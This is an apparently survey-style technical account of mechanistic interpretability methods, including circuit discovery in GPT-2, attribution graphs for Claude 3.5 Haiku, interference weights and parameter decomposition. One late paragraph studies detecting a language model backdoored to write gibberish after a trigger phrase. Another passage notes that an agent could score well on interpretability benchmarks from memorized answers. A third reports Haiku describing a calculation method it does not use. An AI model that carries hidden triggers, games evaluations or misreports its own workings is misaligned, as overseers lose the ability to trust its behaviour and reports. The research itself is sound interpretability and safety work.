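Ordinary patching also doesn't separate direct effects from indirect ones, since a change to one head's output reaches every later component. Path patching sends the changed output to one chosen recipient and the original output to the rest of the model. It can show, for example, whether a head affects the logits directly or only by changing where a later head attends.

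### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used path patching to find how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely wrong answer is "John", the subject.

The researchers generated 100,000 sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of them. The logits differed by 3.56 on average, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it used different prompts or stricter scoring.

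For the altered prompts, Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names into the same templates. This kept the grammar but removed the repeated name. They then worked backwards from the logits, looking for heads with a large direct effect on them, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. In the order the model runs, the circuit works like this:

1. *Finding the repeated name.* At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the token after it, "went", using records left by previous-token heads. Both types write the position of the first "John" into the stream.
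2. *Moving the information.* At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this information to the final position.
3. *Redirecting attention.* Three name-mover heads compute their queries from the stream at the final position. The information about "John" makes them attend less to that name, so they attend mostly to "Mary".
4. *Copying.* The name movers' OV matrices raise the logit of the name they attend to.

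All three kinds of composition appear here. The induction heads read the previous-token heads' output through their keys, the S-inhibition heads read earlier outputs through their values, and the name movers read the S-inhibition heads' output through their queries.

Wang and colleagues also tested what individual heads do. For each name mover head, they multiplied the stream at a name token by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether that name was among the top five tokens. It was there more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

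The information about "John" was mainly his position in the sentence. When Wang and colleagues changed the position signaled by the duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the name but kept the position, it fell by less than 8% as much. Induction heads are known for copying, but in this circuit they supply a pointer to an earlier token.

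Two other heads did the opposite of name movers and lowered the logit of the name they attended to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong.

A circuit that finds repeated names should make mistakes if both names repeat. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the model then wrongly preferred the subject 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit. The circuit also doesn't fully explain it, because on these prompts the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which was absent from the original sentences.

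### Heads that take over

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the name. They added the eight strongest of these to the circuit as backup name movers. Four already behaved much like ordinary name movers before the ablation, but others didn't, including one that seemed to track the subjects of clauses. The finished circuit has 26 heads: three name movers, eight backups, two negative name movers, four S-inhibition heads, and nine heads that help to find the repeated name.

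This kind of compensation, known as self-repair, makes heads look less important than they are. Suppose a head adds 2 to the correct answer's logit, and later heads add an extra 1.4 when it is missing. Ablating the head then lowers the logit by only 0.6. The 70% repaired in this example is the figure that Heimersheim and Nanda quote from a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, who named the phenomenon the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the remaining 30% is usually still large enough to notice.

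Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues also found self-repair in models trained without it.

### Is the circuit right?

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit, each based on the logit difference:

- *Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit alone matches the whole model. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the altered prompts. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it.
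- *Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to keep matching when both lose the same heads. They did match after random removals and after removals of whole classes. But a search for the worst case found a set of heads whose removal left the two 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original logit difference.
- *Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to contribute. Each one changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, sometimes only after the removal of other heads that could do the same job.

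Faithfulness alone is a weak test. A simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But the simpler circuit did worse on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads.

The failed worst-case test means GPT-2 small has ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't capture. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which ran normally in all these experiments. Removing any one MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task.

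### Scores depend on how researchers ablate

The 87% figure also depends on choices that seem minor, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found when they varied the test in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but replaced whole head outputs. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced the values passed along individual connections, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Scores fell when they used activations from individual altered prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated the other heads' outputs at every token instead of only at tokens outside the circuit.

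The order of averaging and dividing also affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave lower scores. The percentages for single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands, so a good average can hide a poor match on many prompts.

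Every choice of ablation affects which connections seem necessary, even in a compiled Tracr model, where the right circuit should be known. In the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens so far, one connection carries information about positions to a head. This information is the same for every input, so replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zeros removes the information and breaks the program.

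Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In the indirect-object case, replacing activations with zeros would test for everything the model needs to answer with a name at all. Replacing them with averages over sentences with the same grammar preserves the model's ability to answer with a name, so it tests only how the model chooses between the names.

### Automated search

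Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, which took many rounds of patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph, with components such as heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Working backwards from the output, it replaces the value each edge carries with the value from an altered prompt. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

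Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable on other tasks. On the indirect-object task, it missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its measure, because deleting them increases that difference. Its results also changed a lot with the threshold and the measure.

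ACDC is slow, because it tests one edge at a time. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, test all the edges together by giving each one a number *z* between 0 and 1. The component at the end of the edge then receives

*z* × (normal value) + (1 − *z*) × (value from the altered prompt)

Gradient descent adjusts the *z* values, but not the model's weights, to match the full model's predictions while keeping few edges. At the end, each *z* becomes 0 or 1.

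Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on the indirect-object task with 400 examples. Each method kept about 3.4% of the edges. KL divergence measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the model's, and is zero if they are identical.

| Method | How it chooses edges | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Tests them one at a time | 0.88 | 11.3 hours |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates every edge's effect from gradients | 3.66 | 43 seconds |
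| Edge Pruning | Learns *z* for all edges together | 0.22 | 49 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than chance at this size.

Edge Pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times as large as GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". With three solved examples in the prompt, a circuit with 1,464 of the model's 3,872,820 edges reached 87.25% accuracy, compared with 89.25% for the full model. With instructions instead of examples, a circuit with 1,041 edges reached 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model uses much of the same computation for both kinds of prompt.

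But nobody has worked out what those edges compute. For a model of this size, finding the relevant connections is now much easier than explaining them. Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of the circuit by hand and left a full interpretation for future work.

Automated methods are hard to evaluate. Many tests compare the result with a published circuit, but the people who found that circuit may have missed parts of it. Researchers have also begun to give the whole task to AI agents, whose training data may include the published answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints a GPT-5 response that describes the indirect-object circuit and its main types of head, apparently from memory. The response misattributes the work to Anthropic, though Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. It also wrongly describes S-inhibition heads as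 suppressing the subject's logit, when they mainly change where the name movers attend. An agent could use such memorized information to score well on the indirect-object task without discovering much.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A circuit made of whole heads and MLPs is coarse because each of these components does many unrelated jobs, as single neurons often do too. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore built circuits from features, which were found with a transcoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit represents a feature, which researchers label by looking at the text that activates it.

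In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises errors in the reconstructed outputs, as well as the number and strength of active features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, has up to 30 million features.

The copy is far from exact. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer test model with the largest transcoder they had trained for it. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original had answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on easier text.

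To explain the model's answer to a particular prompt, they correct the copy by adding an error node wherever the transcoder's reconstruction differs from the real MLP output, and by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation divisors, much as Golden did. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work the same way.

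The input to each feature is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and error nodes. An earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by a virtual weight, so an activation of 3 and a virtual weight of 0.5 give a contribution of 1.5. An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and these contributions as edges. The transcoder makes this sum possible by replacing the MLPs, whose nonlinear functions prevented the input from being split into separate contributions.

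The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Removing the least influential parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The smaller graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group related features by hand.

The graph describes the copy, so researchers need to test it against the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The graph contained a group of features for Texas. When they suppressed these features and activated features for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

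### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer in parallel:

1. Early features represent each number in several ways, including its last digit and its rough size.
2. On one set of pathways, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates features for sums ending in 5.
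3. On other pathways, features for the rough sizes of the two numbers activate features for sums near 92.
4. The results combine. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and features for sums ending in 95 raise the logit of that answer.

The features in step 2 act as entries in a lookup table. The model needs such an intermediate step because a feature's input is a sum. Suppose a feature reads the two numbers directly, with *g* the contribution of the first number and *h* that of the second. Then

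[*g*(1) + *h*(4)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(3)] = [*g*(1) + *h*(3)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(4)]

If the feature activates for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are above its threshold, so at least one bracket on the right must be too. The feature would then also activate for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't represent "the sum is 5". Separate features for particular combinations of digits avoid this problem, and a later feature can combine those that give the same result.

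To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of groups of features in Haiku. Reversing the features for the final 6 weakened the last-digit pathway but left most of the size pathway intact, and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning it should have given 92. The experiments are better evidence that there are two separate kinds of pathway than they are for any exact rule for the digits.

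When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had reached 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph shows no carrying step. The model probably learned to describe this school method from explanations people had written, while training separately produced the pathways that do the sum. Its description is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates.

### What attribution graphs leave out

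Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are selected successes, and they estimate that even in these, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. One reason is the error nodes, which have no inputs in the graph and no interpretation, so a pathway traced back to one stops there.

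Another gap is that the graphs show what information a head moved between tokens, but not why it attended to those tokens. In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects attention patterns. The addition experiments have the same limitation, because they kept attention fixed while changing the features.

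*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Anthropic, addresses this by writing each attention score as a sum of terms, one for each pair of features at the two tokens, much as Elhage and colleagues did with the outputs of earlier heads. The largest terms show which features made the head attend from one token to the other.

Other researchers can now make such graphs for models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, *circuit-tracer*, and a website for exploring the results. The library computes the graph and lets users test the graph by changing features, but it requires a transcoder already trained for the model.

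Each graph describes a single prompt. The graph for 36 + 59 doesn't establish how Haiku adds 47 and 18. The indirect-object circuit is similarly limited to sentences built from 15 templates. To study addition more generally, Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights, which stay the same on every prompt. Many of the largest virtual weights connect features that never activate together, so they don't affect what the model does.

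## Can the program be read directly from the weights?

A model's weights are the same on every prompt, so reading them directly would give a single account of the whole program, including what it does on untried inputs. Elhage and colleagues came close to this for one-layer models without MLPs. It is much harder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has many unused virtual weights.

Several earlier methods also read weights without running the model. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) uses the embedding matrix to translate parameters into scores for tokens. After GPT-2 had trained on film reviews, this method translated the changes in its weights into words that describe opinions of films. Other researchers used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by strength. Pearce and colleagues (2024) studied bilinear MLPs, which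 are easier to analyse with algebra because they replace the activation function with a product of two linear functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) argues that circuit work on weight matrices usually starts from a known behaviour and looks for the weights behind it, so it doesn't explain the model as a whole.

### Why overlapping features have overlapping connections

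Even a perfect list of features wouldn't make the virtual weights easy to read, because features that share dimensions also share the weights that connect them. Researchers call this weight superposition, and large models can't avoid it. In Llama 3 8B, for example, a stream of 4,096 numbers has to produce scores for more than 128,000 tokens (*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2025).

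The smallest example has three features in two dimensions. Suppose a circuit only has to pass on three features unchanged: "French", "legal text" and "computer code". With three dimensions, each feature could have its own, and the table of virtual weights would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. With two dimensions, the best arrangement puts the three directions 120 degrees apart, and the virtual weights are the dot products of those directions:

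| From | To French | To legal text | To code |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Legal text | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The circuit needs only the three 1s. Someone who read the table as a program would also conclude that French text suppresses legal text, though nothing in training rewarded that.

No other choice of directions removes all these extra weights. The table is the product of a 3 × 2 matrix and a 2 × 3 matrix, so its rank is at most 2, but a table with zeros everywhere except on the diagonal would have rank 3.

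The extra weights often do no harm. If the input contains only the French feature, the three outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns them into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If the input contains both the French and legal-text features, the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each feature that is present has half its correct value.

### A toy model and two definitions

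Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the same problem with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature being active 2% of the time. Their network compresses the features and then tries to recover them:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Here *x* lists the strengths of the 100 features, *W* is a 20 × 100 matrix and *b* is a list of biases. *W* has 2,000 parameters, but the table of virtual weights, *U* = *W*ᵀ*W*, has 10,000 entries. A perfect copying circuit would use only the 100 diagonal entries.

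Interference weights are the entries that exist only because the features share dimensions. Olah and colleagues consider two ways to make this precise:

- *Difference from an ideal.* The interference in a weight is its observed value minus the value it would have if the features weren't in superposition.
- *Effect on the loss.* Researchers set one virtual weight to zero and measure the change, Δ*L* = loss without the weight − loss with it. If Δ*L* is zero or negative, the weight is interference.

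In the three-feature example, both definitions classify the −0.5 weights as interference. When French and legal text are both present, each output is 0.5 too low, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Removing the weight from legal text to French restores the French output to 1 and halves the error. The definitions differ when, for example, a useful weight should be 1 but superposition has shrunk it to 0.8. The missing 0.2 is interference under the first definition, while the whole weight is real under the second.

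Olah and colleagues trained the toy model twice from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Scatter plots from actual one-layer language models had shown a similar pattern, which is indirect evidence that those models contain interference weights too.

In this toy model, a reader could pick out the real weights fairly well by ignoring small ones. That doesn't work in language models, where real and interference weights can be the same size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in size with a second toy model, which compresses a more complicated circuit between 128 features into 16 dimensions.

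Some weights between overlapping features help the network instead of causing interference. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that their overlap strengthens the signal. If French and legal text usually appeared together, a positive weight between their features would help the network recover both.

Computing Δ*L* for every virtual weight is impractical in a large model. The 30 million features of Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder, for example, form 9 × 10¹⁴ ordered pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore tested signs that a weight is real that are easier to compute, such as its size, its average effect on its target and how often it has any effect. These signs were more promising for finding the weights that matter most to the loss than for finding every real weight.

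Testing weights one at a time also misses interactions between them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) returns to the toy model and removes many virtual weights together. Removing one set chosen by its learned ranking reduced the loss below that of the intact model, while other methods had difficulty ranking the interference weights.

It is unclear whether a reader can safely ignore interference weights after finding them. The model does use them, and attackers may be able to exploit them with inputs that combine features in ways natural text never does. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter much less than real ones for alignment, but they aren't fully convinced, and they describe the study as preliminary.

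### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million virtual weights

In a toy model, researchers know in advance which circuit the network should learn. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a transformer trained on real English text and code, where nobody knows the right circuit beforehand. The transformer has one layer, four attention heads, a stream of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation or biases, so every pathway is an exact product of matrices.

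They replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and multiplied out the matrices between every pair of endpoints. The endpoints are the features, the possible next tokens, and the 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions).

| Connection | Size of the table | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input → next token | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Input → feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
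| Feature → next token | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Attention scores between inputs | 5,120 × 5,120, four heads | 104,857,600 |
| Input → next token, through a head | 5,120 × 4,096, four heads | 83,886,080 |
| Input → feature, through a head | 5,120 × 4,096, four heads | 83,886,080 |
| Total | | 331,350,016 |

The original model has about 2.9 million parameters, so the expanded model has about 115 times as many weights. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, it gives exactly the same output as the original. Its weights are much easier to label, because each one connects two things that a person can usually describe.

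### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues ask how much each virtual weight changes the model's predictions and whether the change makes them better or worse.

Effectiveness measures the size of the change. It approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(*a*)

Here *a* lists the amount the weight adds to each logit, and Varₚ is the variance of those amounts, with each token weighted by the probability *p* that the model gives it. If the weight adds the same amount to every logit, the probabilities don't change and the variance is zero.

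If a weight *w* affects only one logit *j*, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½*w*² × average of [*s*² *pⱼ*(1 − *pⱼ*)]

where *s* is the strength of the source, such as 1 if the input token is present and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the source is present. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.5 scores ½ × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.00045. The larger weight has less than 1/270 of the effect, because its target was never a plausible next token.

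Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, the same measurement as Δ*L* in the toy model. For a weight that affects one logit, it has an exact formula:

helpfulness = average of [ln(1 − *pⱼ*(1 − *e*^(−*sw*))) + (*sw* if *j* is the correct token)]

Removing a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.62 nats if that token is correct and lowers it by 0.38 nats if another token is correct. The weight therefore helps on average if its token is correct more than 38% of the time when the source is present. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding out which effect is larger takes a lot of data.

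Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for all 331 million virtual weights, using about 537 million tokens. Calculating helpfulness takes little compute for weights that lead straight to the next token but much more for the rest, so they measured it on random samples of weights, using a billion tokens for each weight.

### What "IN" predicts

The model can finish the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter. When the current token is "IN", it correctly predicts "E", though none of the three main pathways gives "E" its highest score. The top token is " Mrs" for the direct pathway, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. "E" has the highest total because all three pathways give it a fairly high score. For example, if each pathway gave 3 to "E", 5 to its own top token and −1 to the other two pathways' top tokens, "E" would total 9 and each of the top tokens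 only 3.

The largest direct weight from "IN" to a next token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the model's training text. The second term of the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero, and the first term is always negative for a positive weight, so this weight can only increase the loss. It persists because the other pathways almost always override it. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from the same token.

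All the virtual weights from "IN" to the 4,096 possible next tokens pass through a stream of 256 numbers, so training can't change one without changing others. If training had adjusted each one separately, there would have been no reason for this one to become large. The transcoder didn't cause the large weight, because this pathway bypasses the MLP and both of its ends are ordinary tokens.

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness gives a much more sensible list. "T" comes first and "E" second, which matches how often they follow "IN" relative to each other. The other top entries are also capitalised continuations that could plausibly complete a word.

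Sorting virtual weights by effectiveness isn't always necessary and doesn't always work. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest virtual weights already point to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights point to Arabic script. Sorting moves the Arabic tokens down the list but leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

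Large weights can also be misleading when another path cancels their effect. For example, one feature responds to line breaks in lists of code declarations, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The weight from the line-break token is positive but small, and the weights from other kinds of white space are strongly negative.

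These weights combine with signals from the attention heads. When a line break or a space occurs in code, the heads attend to earlier tokens such as "public" and send the feature a positive signal. Because of the negative weights, a space needs a much stronger signal than a line break to activate the feature. The feature therefore recognises line breaks mainly by suppressing its response to everything else. This suppression is visible in the most effective weights but not in the largest ones.

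### How many weights could a reader ignore?

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Share of weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

The intact model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of a model that gives every token the same probability. Removing 85% of the virtual weights therefore eliminates about 1.4% of this improvement. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones did far more damage.

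Even so, 50 million weights is about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly the original number, the model became much worse.

They then asked whether choosing weights more accurately would let them remove many more. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Some of these averages could be positive by chance, but the weights whose helpfulness was statistically significant still made up tens of percent of the sample. Keeping every helpful weight would still leave tens of millions to study in a one-layer model.

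But most of those weights barely matter. Only 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness in the sample. Across the whole model, that is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters. Keeping 99% would take 13.6% of the weights, or about 45 million.

The 2.43% is an estimate, and nobody has built that smaller model. The estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, which can understate the importance of weights that back each other up, as some attention heads do. The pruning table is more direct evidence because it shows what happened when the weights were removed together.

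Pruning the virtual weights also doesn't correspond to any simple edit of the original model. Zeroing the weight from "IN" to "utions" is easy in the expanded table, but no single parameter in the transformer controls that weight.

### A better basis, or a dense computation?

Turner and colleagues conclude that better scores for individual weights won't help much, and that researchers should look for a better basis, meaning the set of units that the weights connect. The units in their study are tokens, positions, transcoder features and possible next tokens.

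Changing the units can turn a dense table into a sparse one. Turner and colleagues give the example of a rule that tokens that end words are followed by tokens that begin new ones. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words and 2,000 begin them. Written as connections between individual tokens, the rule takes 2 million weights, all of them helpful. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes 3,001 weights, with 1,000 into the first unit, one between the two units and 2,000 out of the second.

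The existing basis could be improved. Several of the transcoder's features responded to more than one kind of text, and Turner and colleagues suspect that each of the four attention heads also has several functions. If a feature mixes two properties, it needs the connections of both, which adds to the measured density.

The computation may instead be dense in every basis. Some of what a language model learns is separate facts, such as how often "T" and "E" follow "IN", and regrouping the tokens can't combine facts that have nothing in common. One-layer models may contain especially many such facts, since Elhage and colleagues compared theirs to a very large database. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) cites proofs that modelling a given set of features takes a minimum number of parameters, so a change of basis can't shorten the description indefinitely.

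We can't tell from the measurements which of these views is right, because they all come from one basis in one small model. Helpfulness is concentrated in a few percent of the weights, which is consistent with general rules and a long tail of minor corrections, but also with a model that stored common facts more strongly than rare ones.

The number of weights is also not enough to judge a new basis. The original matrices describe the model exactly with less than 1% as many numbers as the expanded version, but each of those numbers means little on its own. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that removing most of the weights from an image-recognition transformer made the remaining weights more modular, but did not make the model's individual units or features simpler.

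In a better basis, only a few weights would be helpful, and the units each one connects would be understandable. Effectiveness and helpfulness would make it possible to recognise such a basis, but Turner and colleagues haven't found one. Their results are stronger evidence that this basis is inadequate than that a sparse one exists. One possible approach is to learn the units from the weight matrices instead of taking them from the architecture.

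### Can a language model read the weights?

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from the weights alone what some small networks did. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for networks that play simple video games on a 10 × 10 grid. Both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game in all 12 trials, but did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the weights.

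Much of this success came from the first layer, where each weight corresponds to a known square of the grid and a known type of object. A person can see much the same thing in a simple heatmap of those weights. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed the rules. For example, it identified Whac-A-Mole from the nine holes, but described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it.

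Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar limit with Opus 5.5 and small image classifiers. One classifier sorted pictures from a well-known dataset into ten kinds of vehicle and animal. Ahmed rearranged its outputs out of the dataset's usual order. Opus still found which outputs belonged together, but it named them according to the usual order and misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. This was a single run without a calculator or code, so it doesn't show that Opus could never trace the computation.

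Training a model for the task may help, but the steps still have to be explicit. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned to predict the output of a one-layer transformer whose stream has eight numbers. The fine-tuned model succeeded only when the procedure broke the calculation into steps.

The results are weaker still on language models. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two models with 190 million parameters, one of which they had trained to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Astra identified the altered model in all 10 runs when the harmful examples were present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they appeared only at the end of training. It never found the trigger or described what the model did.

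Reading the program from the weights works much better when the weights are sparse and follow a plan. Astra had written one of the game-playing networks by choosing its weights directly, and only 815 of the 20,486 were non-zero. Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated that network back into a Python program. They were allowed to use code to analyse the weights but not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Networks that learn the same games through ordinary training use nearly all of their weights.

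## Can trained weights be split into parts that each do one job?

Turner and colleagues called for better units, and parameter decomposition looks for them in the weights. It writes a network's weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces, trained so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

Trained weights can be split into parts that each do one job only if the network leaves many of those parts unused on each input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The fact may be spread across many neurons in several layers, but they argue that a single direction in the space of all the weights still encodes it. Removing that direction should change the network's output only when it uses the fact.

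### Rank-one pieces

The pieces are usually rank-one matrices, which researchers call parameter subcomponents. Each piece takes the dot product of its input with a read direction, then outputs a write direction multiplied by that number. For example, a piece with read direction (1, 0) and write direction (0, 3) turns the input (2, 5) into 2 × (0, 3) = (0, 6).

Every matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, and if its rank is two or more, there are infinitely many ways to split it. A decomposition can also have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. This matters for features in superposition, because three features that share two dimensions may each need their own piece. The hard part is deciding which split describes what the network does.

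Braun and colleagues proposed three criteria in January 2025:

- *Faithfulness.* The parts add up to the network's original weights. This is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, since different weights can give the same behaviour.
- *Minimality.* The network needs as few parts as possible on any input.
- *Simplicity.* Each part involves as little machinery as possible, which they measured by the rank of its matrices and the number of layers it covers.

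Together, these criteria favour the shortest description of the machinery the network uses on each input. A list of what every neuron does would also be accurate, but much longer, and many of its entries would describe several unrelated jobs.

### Attribution-based and stochastic decomposition

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), used gradients to estimate how much each part affected the output on a given input. It then ran the network with only the *k* most influential parts and trained them to match the original output. Two further losses kept the sum of the parts close to the original weights and penalised high-rank parts.

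Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks small enough to work out the correct split by other means. One had 50 neurons and had learned to compute *x* + ReLU(*x*) separately for 100 inputs, so it had to use each neuron for several functions. APD found a part for each function, and each part was spread over many neurons.

APD was impractical for much larger models. Each part was a complete set of weights, so splitting GPT-2 small into 1,000 parts would mean storing about 124 billion numbers. Researchers also had to choose *k* in advance, and APD relied on gradients, which often give poor estimates of what removing a part would do.

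Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, fixed these three problems in June 2025. Their method, SPD, uses rank-one pieces that each belong to a single matrix. In place of *k* and the gradient estimates, small extra networks learn to predict each piece's causal importance *g* on the current input, between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the piece by a random number called a mask:

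*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*, with *r* drawn evenly between 0 and 1

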